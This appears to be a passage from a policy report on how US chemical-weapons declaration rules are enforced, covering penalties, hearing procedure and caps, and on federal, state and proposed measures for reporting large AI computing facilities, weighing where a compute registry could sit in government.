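A company can face a penalty for refusing, disrupting or delaying an inspection, or for failing to keep a required record, send a required filing or give officials access to its records. Part 719 defines "report" to include declarations and advance notices, so the penalties cover a missing Schedule 1 import notice as well as a missing annual declaration.

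In every case, the company must have acted "willfully". The word comes from section 405 of the Act, and neither department's rules define it. In other civil statutes, American courts have generally read it to cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The Act's criminal penalty supports this reading. It applies only to someone who "knowingly" commits one of these willful violations, and Congress would not have needed to add "knowingly" if "willfully" already meant the same thing.

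Suppose the phosphorus trichloride plant misses its deadline of 28 February 2028. If the declaration arrives on 20 March because the employee who handled the forms had left, the company was careless, but BIS would struggle to show that it acted willfully. BIS would have the same difficulty if the company's chemist had wrongly but honestly concluded that the plant was below the threshold. If BIS wrote to the company twice and it still sent nothing, a judge could easily find that the failure was willful, because a company that has received a letter from BIS can no longer plead ignorance.

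This requirement suits a system in which companies decide for themselves whether the rules cover them, but it also means that BIS cannot fine companies for ordinary lateness. A deliberately late declaration is a violation, since the duty is to file in accordance with the Regulations, including their deadlines. But the maximum fine is the same whether the declaration is a day late or never arrives, so the threat of a larger fine gives a company that has missed its deadline no reason to hurry.

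The government can also ask a federal court to order a company to do anything the Act requires, including file the form, and that provision does not mention willfulness. A company that ignored the order would be in contempt of court. For a company that refuses to file, this is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

The Justice Department can also decide to bring criminal charges. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, and under the general federal sentencing law a company convicted of an offense of that grade can be fined up to $200,000.

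### From the letter of intent to the final order

The table sets out a civil case from start to finish.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent to charge | BIS's Office of Export Enforcement | BIS sets the time for a reply |
| Notice of Violation and Assessment (NOVA) | Secretary of State, at BIS's request | None |
| Request for a hearing | Company | 15 days |
| Written answer | Company | 30 days after the request |
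| Hearing and initial decision | Administrative law judge | 30 days' notice of the hearing, unless the parties agree on a date |
| Petition for review | Company or government | 7 days after the judge certifies the decision |
| Final decision | Secretary of State | 30 days after the judge certifies the decision |
| Appeal | Company, to a federal court of appeals | 30 days after the final order |
| Payment | Company | 30 days after the order takes effect, unless it allows longer |

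The letter of intent is optional and does not start the case. BIS encloses a draft of the NOVA and a proposed order with the penalty amount, and offers to discuss a settlement. If the two sides agree, BIS sends the agreement to the Secretary of State for signature, and no judge is involved. Neither side can reopen or appeal a settled case. However, the settlement does not bind the Justice Department, so a company that settles could still be prosecuted.

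If the company does not respond or the talks fail, BIS asks the Secretary to issue the NOVA, which is the formal complaint. Under both departments' rules, the Secretary "will" issue it if the request is lawful. Read literally, this limits the Secretary to a legal check at this stage, so the Secretary could not turn down a sound case because it was too small or came at an awkward time diplomatically. The rules use the same word for settlements, although State's version also covers what happens if the Secretary refuses to sign one.

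If a company does not request a hearing, the Secretary signs the proposed order, and nobody can appeal it. A company that requests a hearing must then answer every allegation. Any allegation it does not deny counts as admitted, and it normally loses any defense it leaves out of its answer.

An administrative law judge, who hears cases within the executive branch, conducts the hearing, usually in Washington. The hearing is closed to the public unless the judge finds a good reason to open it. Witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination, but the courts' rules of evidence do not apply. The judge can replace a confidential document with a summary, which is useful in cases about production figures.

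The government has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. If it does, the judge sets the penalty by considering how serious the violation was, how far the company was to blame, its past violations, its ability to pay and how a fine would affect its business. The judge must also consider whether the company had an internal compliance program, so a firm that trained staff and kept a filing calendar can argue for a smaller fine.

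### The Secretary's thirty days

The Secretary of State has 30 days after the judge's decision to modify or cancel it, or the decision becomes final. Either side can petition for review within seven days, and the Secretary has three days to accept or decline, without having to give reasons. The Secretary can also start a review without a petition.

State's rule then allows ten days for written arguments and five for replies. Weekends do not count in periods of seven days or less. If the judge certified a decision on a Monday and everyone used all the time allowed, the petition would arrive on day 9, the Secretary would accept it on day 14, and the arguments would arrive on day 24. The last reply would be due on day 31, one day after the Secretary's 30-day deadline to decide, which cannot be extended. In practice, the Secretary would have to accept the petition sooner or set a shorter schedule,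 and the parties would have to file quickly.

Before the Secretary of State decides, the Commerce Department, which brought the charges, reads the arguments and recommends whether to change the judge's decision. The Act applies the general federal law on hearings, which bars staff who prosecuted a case from advising on its outcome, so other Commerce officials would have to write the recommendation. Still, State's rule does not provide for advice from anyone outside Commerce.

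A company can appeal the final order to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., or to one covering a place where it is based or does business. If it neither appeals nor pays, the government can sue for the money with interest, and the court may not reconsider whether the order was right. The government can also deduct the penalty from anything it owes the company, which makes it easy to collect from a federal contractor.

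### Fifteen days or fifteen business days

Under the Act and State's rule, a company has 15 days from the date of the NOVA to request a hearing. Commerce's Part 719 gives it 15 business days from the postmark. For a NOVA dated and postmarked on Monday 11 September 2028, the deadline would be 26 September under State's rule and 2 October under Commerce's.

Part 719 is inconsistent about the deadline for demanding a hearing. A later section, on extensions, refers to a requirement to demand one "within 15 days" and does not allow anyone to change it. A company that relied on the longer period could therefore lose both the hearing and the right to appeal. It might argue that it had followed the regulations BIS enclosed with the NOVA, but counting calendar days is safer.

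The rules also differ on access to records. Part 719 penalizes a company that refuses to show officials any record it has to keep, including confidential ones. The State Department's rule mentions only records that are exempt from disclosure. Under that wording, a company could face a penalty for withholding its confidential production logs but not its ordinary ones, which is almost certainly unintended.

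### What a violation can cost

In 1998 Congress capped the penalty at $5,000 for each violation involving filings or records and $25,000 for each violation involving inspections. Each additional day an inspection violation continues counts as a separate violation. Agencies normally adjust such caps for inflation every year, and the State Department's rule now sets them at $9,624 and $48,119.

Part 719 still lists the 1998 figures. The Commerce Department's current penalties, listed in the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, match State's, so the higher caps apply. A company that read only Part 719 would expect a maximum of about half the real one.

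The penalty caps were not adjusted for inflation in 2026. The law ties each year's increase to the consumer price index of the previous October, and the government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing a figure for October 2025. Vought (2026), the White House budget director, concluded in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that the law allowed no substitute figure, and told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. An increase of 2.6 percent, as in 2025, would have added only about $250 to the cap for filings and $1,250 to the cap for inspections.

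| Violation | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One missing declaration | 1 × $9,624 | $9,624 |
| February and September declarations both missing | 2 × $9,624 | $19,248 |
| Both missing for three years | 6 × $9,624 | $57,744 |
| Refusing an inspection for ten days | 10 × $48,119 | $481,190 |

With the figures printed in Part 719, one missing declaration would cost at most $5,000 and a ten-day refusal $250,000.

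A company would probably never owe the full amount for a ten-day refusal. An inspection of a Schedule 3 site lasts at most 24 hours, and inspectors who were refused entry would not wait ten days. Neither department's rule makes clear whether the violation continues after they leave. The company could argue that the violation ended when the inspection would have ended, which would limit the penalty to one or two days' worth, at most $96,238.

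Filing a declaration can lead to an inspection that costs more than the maximum fine for not filing. By 2006, companies reported spending about $24,000 on the average inspection, two and a half times today's maximum fine. A company that cared only about money and expected an inspection would have little reason to declare. The temptation not to file is smaller for most sites, because they are unlikely to be inspected and filing takes a few days of staff time a year.

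Penalties are much higher for illegally importing scheduled chemicals from countries outside the Convention, because this violates the emergency powers law. BIS refers such cases to the Justice Department, and the State Department has no role in them. Part 719 is out of date here too, because it gives a maximum civil penalty of $50,000, whereas Commerce's list gives $377,700.

### One published case

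Under Part 719, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must post every Notice of Violation and Assessment (NOVA), settlement and final order on its website. Its *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations* page lists one case, against Geomet Technologies, L.L.C., with an order dated 24 March 2011, but doesn't give the charge or the amount. A BIS page archived in 2013 has the same single entry.

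If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has followed its own rule on publication, there has been one penalty order in nearly 27 years. BIS received and verified 784 declarations and reports in fiscal 2005, and at that rate companies would have sent about 20,000 since 2000.

The list would not show cases that ended with a warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, but its annual report does not break them down by regulation, so the number issued under the Act is unknown. The BIS reading room keeps warning letters in a separate folder from cases under the Regulations, and a count could start there.

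None of the 53 administrative actions in the same annual report was under the Regulations. This is weaker evidence than the list of cases, because Congress requires that report to cover export controls.

### The comparison with Applied Materials

In February 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. The company had exported equipment to a buyer on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. The penalty did not need the Secretary of State's signature. BIS described it as the statutory maximum and the second-largest penalty of its kind that the bureau had ever imposed.

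At the maximum penalty, a company would have to omit about 26,000 declarations, or refuse an inspection every day for more than 14 years, to owe $252 million under the Act. The difference comes mainly from how the two laws calculate the cap. For an export violation, BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The cap grows with the sale, and a $252 million penalty at twice the transaction value implies shipments worth about $126 million. A missing declaration involves no sale, and its cap is the same for a small laboratory and a multinational.

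Ordinary export cases also bring much larger fines. BIS imposed civil penalties in ten of its 53 actions in fiscal 2025, totaling about $108 million. The smallest was $180,000, against the Indium Corporation of America for sending solder worth less than $100,000 to Russia without a license. Hallewell Ventures owed $374,474 for a single violation, re-exporting a business jet to Russia.

These exporters broke a ban, however. A company that does not declare has withheld information, so other penalties for withholding information from the Commerce Department are a fairer comparison.

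| Violation | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| Missing declaration under the Act | $9,624 |
| Late export data for the Census Bureau | $1,740 a day, up to $17,412 |
| Violation of the nuclear Additional Protocol law | $39,106 |
| Missing information on international investment and trade in services | $59,114 |

The chemical penalty is the lowest of the four. Only the Census Bureau's increases with each day of delay. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which collects the investment data, has a minimum fine of $5,911.

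The nuclear law is the closest parallel, since BIS collects declarations under it for a similar treaty purpose and also begins enforcement with a letter of intent. Congress passed it eight years after the chemical Act and allowed harsher penalties. According to the eCFR, the criminal maximum is five years in prison, against one year under the chemical Act. Congress evidently did not regard the chemical Act's penalty amounts as a model, but it has left them unchanged except for inflation.

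### Cooperation or weak enforcement

The small fines may well reflect success. The chemical industry wanted the Convention, and a plant that has already built a filing routine has little to gain by abandoning it. If companies fix the errors found by inspectors when BIS asks them to, a penalty case would add cost and resentment without improving the data.

But the list of penalties would probably be nearly empty even if many companies broke the rules. To collect at most $9,624 for a missing declaration, BIS has to prove willfulness, persuade the State Department's lawyers and possibly argue before a judge, and then the Secretary of State can change the result. The same enforcement office could spend that time on an export case worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

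The evidence for cooperation is much better for companies that file than for those that never have. BIS learns about a company that has never filed only if BIS thinks to ask, or if someone reports the company to the addresses both departments publish for such reports. Such a company also has the best defense against a charge of willfulness, because it can say it did not know the rules applied.

To better estimate how many companies fail to declare, the government could compare BIS's register with the production data that chemical makers send to the Environmental Protection Agency, and publish the number of plants that should have declared but did not. More fines would not settle that question. A low number would show that the system works with small penalties, while a high one would mean that the good record covers only the companies that chose to take part.

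The caps on chemical fines would be too low for a compute registry. The smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues would register contains about $500,000 worth of chips, and a $9,624 fine is less than 2 percent of that. The owner of a data center that costs billions would not notice the fine. A registry could keep the willfulness test for honest mistakes and add a daily charge that begins when the government notifies the owner that a filing is missing.

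## What the United States has tried and proposed for reporting large computing facilities

The federal government has tried once to make companies report their large computing clusters. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require these reports, and BIS, the Commerce bureau that collects the chemical declarations, drafted a rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule. Most proposals since then have focused on data centers' electricity use. The closest thing to a federal list of data centers is a survey that the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, proposed in November 2026.

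### The 2023 order and the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups. Companies developing the most capable AI models had to report on their training, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, which are most of what a compute registry would contain.

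Congress had passed no AI law like the 1998 chemical Act, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law. It lets the President require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when necessary to administer the law, including to study whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

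BIS therefore had to present AI reporting as a study of the defense industry. In the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI models, so the government needs to know how many companies are developing advanced models or own the hardware to do so. This argument supports reporting clusters better than reporting safety tests, because defense industry surveys normally measure productive capacity, not whether a product could help someone make a biological weapon.

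The Defense Production Act let BIS move quickly. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. By comparison, Commerce took 14 months after the chemical Act to issue its declaration rules. But a survey reaches only the companies an agency already knows about, so BIS also drafted a permanent rule that would require companies to come forward themselves.

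### The September 2024 proposed rule

BIS published the proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and allowed 30 days for comments. It would have applied to two activities:

- training an AI model with more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines are connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

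A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The proposed rule did not specify whether to count operations on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s by the first count and 50,000 by the second. At the price implied by the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, that many chips would cost between $1.6 billion and $3.1 billion. The treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is thousands of times lower.

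BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. The 2023 order had covered machines in a single data center connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the speed and dropped the single-data-center requirement, so machines spread over several buildings would have counted as one cluster if their connections were fast enough. A company could still have avoided reporting by linking two halves of a cluster more slowly, since the rule would have treated them as two smaller clusters.

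Companies would have had to report by email every quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and include activities planned for the next six months. If the rule had been in force, a company planning to open a cluster in August 2025 would have had to notify BIS by 15 April.

BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. The chemical system uses fixed forms, which make figures easier to add up, but individual questions suit a field in which BIS does not yet know what it needs to ask.

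However, the proposed rule would have worked poorly as a facility register. It listed four topics that BIS's questions had to cover, all about models: training, control of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), safety tests and other risks. BIS could have asked about a cluster's location and computing power, as the order required, but the rule did not require it to.

The draft also covered coming into possession of a cluster, whereas the order covered possessing one. Read literally, the draft would have required a company that bought a cluster and then changed nothing to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. The company could then have stopped filing, even if the cluster ran for years longer. A chemical plant, by contrast, files every year for as long as it stays above the threshold.

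The rule applied to American citizens and residents, to entities organized under American law, including their foreign branches, and to individuals in the United States. An American company would therefore have had to report a cluster run by its branch abroad. The chemical Regulations, by contrast, cover plants in the United States, whoever owns them.

### How few companies, and what protection they had

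BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or at least 333 hours per company, compared with about 22 for the average respondent in the chemical system. With so few companies, BIS could have known each of them well and would easily have noticed a missing filing, but hundreds of smaller clusters would have gone unreported.

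BIS would have treated the answers as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. This test is simpler than the chemical Act's, under which the State Department normally has to notify the company, which can ask for a hearing. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to collect and store it, but its draft had companies send their first notifications by ordinary email.

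The rule set no penalty of its own. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who willfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is about the same as the one for a missing chemical declaration, but the government has to win a criminal conviction to collect it.

### What the revocation did

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. BIS never finalized its reporting rule, so the rule does not require any company to report a cluster. The January 2024 survey is the only collection that BIS completed under the order.

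The revocation removed the instruction to Commerce but not its power to survey companies. The 2012 delegation did not depend on Biden's order, and BIS's general rules for industry surveys are still in force. BIS could therefore send AI companies another mandatory survey under existing law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, most of which is temporary.

The duty to report computing clusters existed only in Biden's executive order, which lasted less than 15 months. The Act itself requires chemical declarations, so that duty would remain if a president revoked Clinton's executive order.

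### Bills that would choose a department

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*. They wanted anyone selling or renting out large amounts of computing hardware to report big purchases and uses, and suggested the threshold in Biden's order as a possible trigger. They left open whether the reports should go to a new interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. Their December 2024 bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, assigned this role to a new office within Commerce.

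The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a testing program at the Department of Energy, with a civil penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The program would collect information about models and their developers, but the requirement applies only when someone trains a model, so the owner of a cluster who rents it to others would have nothing to submit.

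In 2026 several senators proposed electricity bills that would record facilities. Hawley published the *GRID Act* (2026) in February. It covers private companies that own or operate a data center with a power demand of at least 20 megawatts, or plan to within five years. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills, the Secretary, presumably of Energy, would have 90 days after enactment to set up public reporting.

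The GRID Act would require companies to estimate a new data center's utility use for its first year of operation and each of the following five. For an existing data center, they would also report actual use for the previous five years. They would have to disclose their agreements with utilities and any land they buy or lease for data centers. Land deals would show where a company plans to build well before it installs any chips, and no chemical declaration gives such early notice. Congress.wiki, another summary site, puts the minimum civil penalty at $1 million a day.

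Senator Dick Durbin's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* would leave collection to states that set up a program. In other states, operators would report to the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy and Agriculture Departments. The three agencies would jointly fine an operator $20,000 for each day of a negligent violation. States could set their own fines.

Negligence is much easier to prove than the willfulness that the chemical Act requires. An operator that forgot a filing for ten days would owe $200,000, while a chemical company would probably owe nothing for the same lapse. But the chemical system's experience with two departments suggests that three agencies sharing responsibility for one fine could struggle to act quickly.

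Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would require data centers of 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity and water use. It would also exclude AI data centers from bonus depreciation, a tax rule that lets companies deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately. The tax provision would give the government another way to learn about facilities, since a company has to describe an investment to deduct it.

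The GRID Act and Warner's bill set their thresholds in megawatts, which are easier to check than computing power because utilities meter electricity use. But megawatts are only a rough guide to AI capacity. An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, so a cluster at BIS's threshold would need 65 to 130 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a 20-megawatt site full of them could have several times the computing power of one with older chips. A site could also use the same power for ordinary web hosting or cryptocurrency mining.

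### The Energy Information Administration's survey

In 2024, EIA used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, but stopped after two mining companies sued, claiming that the survey was rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. In March 2026, it began voluntary pilot surveys of data centers. It had identified 196 companies running data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one of its data centers (EIA, 2026).

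The same month, Hawley and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked EIA for a mandatory survey. In a letter published by Warren's office, they argued that the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 already lets EIA require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". EIA replied that it planned to develop such a survey, as Warren announced in *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026).

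On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every American data center with a design capacity of at least one megawatt for its computing equipment. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the form, or about 8.7 hours each, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would run in 2027 and cover 2026. Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs approval from the White House budget office.

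EIA did not state in its notice whether companies would have to answer, though it called the planned survey mandatory in its April reply to the senators. Owners who want to stay unnoticed could ignore a voluntary form. The 1974 law gives EIA a good basis for requiring answers, and two months of public comment would address part of the complaint the miners made in 2024.

A one-megawatt threshold corresponds to fewer than 800 H100s, so the survey would include far more sites than BIS's 2024 rule. The smallest clusters covered by Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would still be about 50 times too small to be included. The definition covers separate buildings and defined areas within a building. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), it also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, which would avoid the problem of clusters spread over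 several buildings.

If the survey becomes mandatory, it would probably give the government its first nearly complete list of large data centers. But EIA would publish only totals, and it would collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which restricts their use to statistical purposes unless the respondent consents to another use.

EIA could therefore tell Congress how much electricity data centers use, but it could not pass a list of addresses to BIS or to foreign inspectors. Although the senators asked it to publish the information, it could publish only totals. The restriction encourages honest answers, because companies have less to fear from a statistical agency than from an enforcement office. A registry meant to support a treaty would need a different legal basis from the start.

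### Reports from the power companies

Only one of the federal bills on this subject has become law, and it does not mention AI chips. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, two days after the House passed it by 249 votes to 176, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* (2026). Most of its provisions on data centers concern who pays for the power lines that serve them. 商傳媒 reported that it also requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, the annual report that EIA collects from electric utilities.

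According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the reporting section of the September draft defined a data center entity as an electricity customer, or a group of customers in one place, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. The definition covered AI, cloud services and cryptocurrency mining, but not a factory's own server room. Before passing the bill, Congress cut one deadline for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines, from 270 days to 90, and it may have changed the definitions too.

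Utility filings could help a government find data centers that their owners don't report, a check that the chemical system lacks. The owner of a large data center normally buys power from a company that has to report its sales, so a government could compare the utilities' filings with the owners' and ask about sites where they don't match. The comparison would miss data centers that generate their own electricity, and it could not show what equipment is inside.

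FERC has also approved a rule under which utilities report any customer using at least 50 megawatts to a register of large loads. According to 商傳媒, the rule applies in the region where PJM runs the power grid, which covers much of the eastern United States. A cluster of H100s at BIS's 2024 threshold would have been on that register if its operator had bought power in that region. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes technical standards for the grid, has proposed a separate reliability standard for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at more than 100 kilovolts.

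### State laws and the White House accord

The states have focused on the companies that develop AI models. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties, including publishing a safety framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them per violation.

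Of these laws, New York's RAISE Act comes closest to registering AI companies. WXXI News and Mondaq reported in 2026 that developers had to register from November, before the law takes full effect on 1 January 2027. But a registered developer might rent all its chips from a cloud provider in another state, and a provider that trains no large models itself would have no reason to register.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, and no court can enforce the accord. Reports of the accord mention no government list of models or clusters. On 4 October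 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

The table shows what each measure records.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposed rule of 2024 | Never final | Model developers and cluster owners | Models and new clusters |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Model developers | Models |
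| GRID Act | Bill | Data center owners and operators | Facilities of 20 megawatts or more |
| Durbin's bill | Bill | Data center operators | Facilities |
| Warner's bill | Bill | Data center operators | Facilities of 25 megawatts or more |
| Form EIA-872 | Proposed | Data centers | Facilities of 1 megawatt or more, published only as totals |
| Form 861 changes | Required by law | Utilities | Computing sites as users of electricity |
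| PJM's register of large loads | Approved by FERC | Utilities | Customers using 50 megawatts or more |
| California and New York laws | Enacted | Model developers | Companies and models |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Nobody | No filings |

None of the measures that record facilities covers the type and number of AI chips, although EIA did ask about servers in its pilots. The 2024 rule came closest, since it covered total computing power.

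More proposals are likely soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Reuters expects them to introduce a range of bills on AI and data centers when they take control in 2027 (*US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers with permitting bill*). They campaigned on electricity prices, so their bills may well resemble the GRID Act more than the 2024 rule, with reports going to the Department of Energy.

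## Where a compute registry could sit in government

An argument for copying the chemical arrangement would rest on four claims:

- An agency that already deals with the industry should collect the filings.
- One department should speak for the country abroad.
- Each department should check the other.
- Computing facilities resemble chemical plants closely enough for the same system to work.

If all four claims hold, BIS would collect declarations from data centers and the State Department would deal with foreign governments. The claim about foreign contacts is the weakest, because no AI treaty sets up a body for the State Department to report to.

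### Does BIS know the industry?

BIS has collected chemical declarations since 2000, and since 19 November 2026 it has also regulated some data centers. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

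A registry could borrow this unit, which avoids the 2024 draft's ambiguity about 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. An H100 scores the same with either, because it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast but they are half as long. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also adds up "linked data centers", which are separate sites networked to work as one pool. That would narrow the loophole the 2024 draft left for clusters joined by slower links.

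BIS will also receive monthly reports from companies with American headquarters under a rule that lets them send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a license (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS may soon know more about an American company's chips in Malaysia than about its chips in Virginia.

However, companies accepted Commerce's role under the chemical weapons law partly because they did not fear the department. Commerce was not chosen for its knowledge of the industry. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) knew chemical plants better, but Congress kept EPA staff out of inspections. AI companies have more reason to fear Commerce, because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigates chip smuggling. If a company reported buying 10,000 chips and installing 8,000, BIS investigators would have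 reason to look into the other 2,000.

That would be one of a registry's main benefits, and an honest company could explain the gap. But if the law let BIS use filings to enforce "any other law", as the chemical Act does, the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to file. BIS's relations with exporters may also be weakening. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the Commerce Department as stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

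BIS may also lack the legal authority to run a registry. It used to advise cloud companies that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. It then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If BIS thought it needed a new law for data centers abroad, it would need one even more for a site in Ohio that rents chips to American customers and exports nothing. The Defense Production Act would let BIS survey such a site, but a permanent registry needs a firmer legal basis.

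### BIS's workload and conflicts

BIS lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, after 2024, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. That implies about 430 remain. Export Administration, the unit that handles licenses and has traditionally run the chemical program, lost nearly a fifth of its 218 people, and ten of its 12 most senior posts changed hands.

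Critics link the departures to slow licensing, but nearly all of the slowdown came before them. In a July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Senator Warren contrasted an average of 62 days for a license in 2025 with 38 days in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported 60 days for 2024. BIS processed about a fifth fewer applications in 2025 than in fiscal 2023, but a person familiar with its work told Bloomberg that companies had applied less often and that a 43-day government shutdown had caused delays.

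Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for fiscal 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). For fiscal 2027, BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, more than twice its estimated staff in early 2026. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to find leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The engineers could help a registry, but BIS wants them for license decisions and as witnesses in criminal cases.

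The way Commerce justifies this money would also hurt a registry. Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. A registry whose largest fine for a missing filing was $9,624 could not cover its agents' cost that way, so managers who had to show a return on each agent would send their staff to export cases.

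BIS also runs the investigations behind tariffs on steel, cars, chips and other goods, and it is implementing a rule that keeps foreign adversaries' technology out of American cars. Commerce can assign BIS staff to unrelated work too. Citing The Atlantic, RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that BIS agents had been guarding Lutnick, three or four at a time. Commerce said that the assignments were temporary and that Lutnick faced credible threats. The loss was small for BIS, which has fewer than 200 agents, but a registry team of five could not do its job with three people gone.

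How much a registry would add to this load depends on its threshold. If the registry covered the 1,400 respondents that EIA expects for its data center survey, BIS would have almost three times as many filers as it has in the chemical system. The 2024 draft rule would have added at most 15 filers.

BIS would have a conflict of interest even with more staff. The agency restricts chip exports, but it also helped negotiate AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that depend on selling them chips. Miller & Chevalier describes how export controls are increasingly used as a tool of foreign policy. For example, BIS published a rule covering companies owned by blacklisted foreign firms, then suspended it less than two months later because of trade talks with China. A registry based only on BIS regulations could be suspended in the same way.

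### Speaking abroad without a treaty

The State Department's role in the chemical system depends on an international organization in The Hague with 192 other member countries. AI has no such organization, and no country has promised to give another a list of its data centers, so a State Department office for compute declarations would have nobody to send them to.

Congress could deal with this by naming State as the foreign contact in the law and having that role begin when an agreement takes effect. The United States did much the same with the nuclear Additional Protocol. It finished its domestic rules before the protocol took effect.

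Without a treaty, a compute registry would probably meet more resistance from industry. American chemical firms stood to lose foreign customers if the United States stayed out of the Convention, but data center owners would lose nothing if the United States had no registry. Congress could offer them something in return, such as one federal form to replace several. A purely domestic registry would, however, send no secrets abroad, so it would not need the chemical Act's sanctions on foreign leakers.

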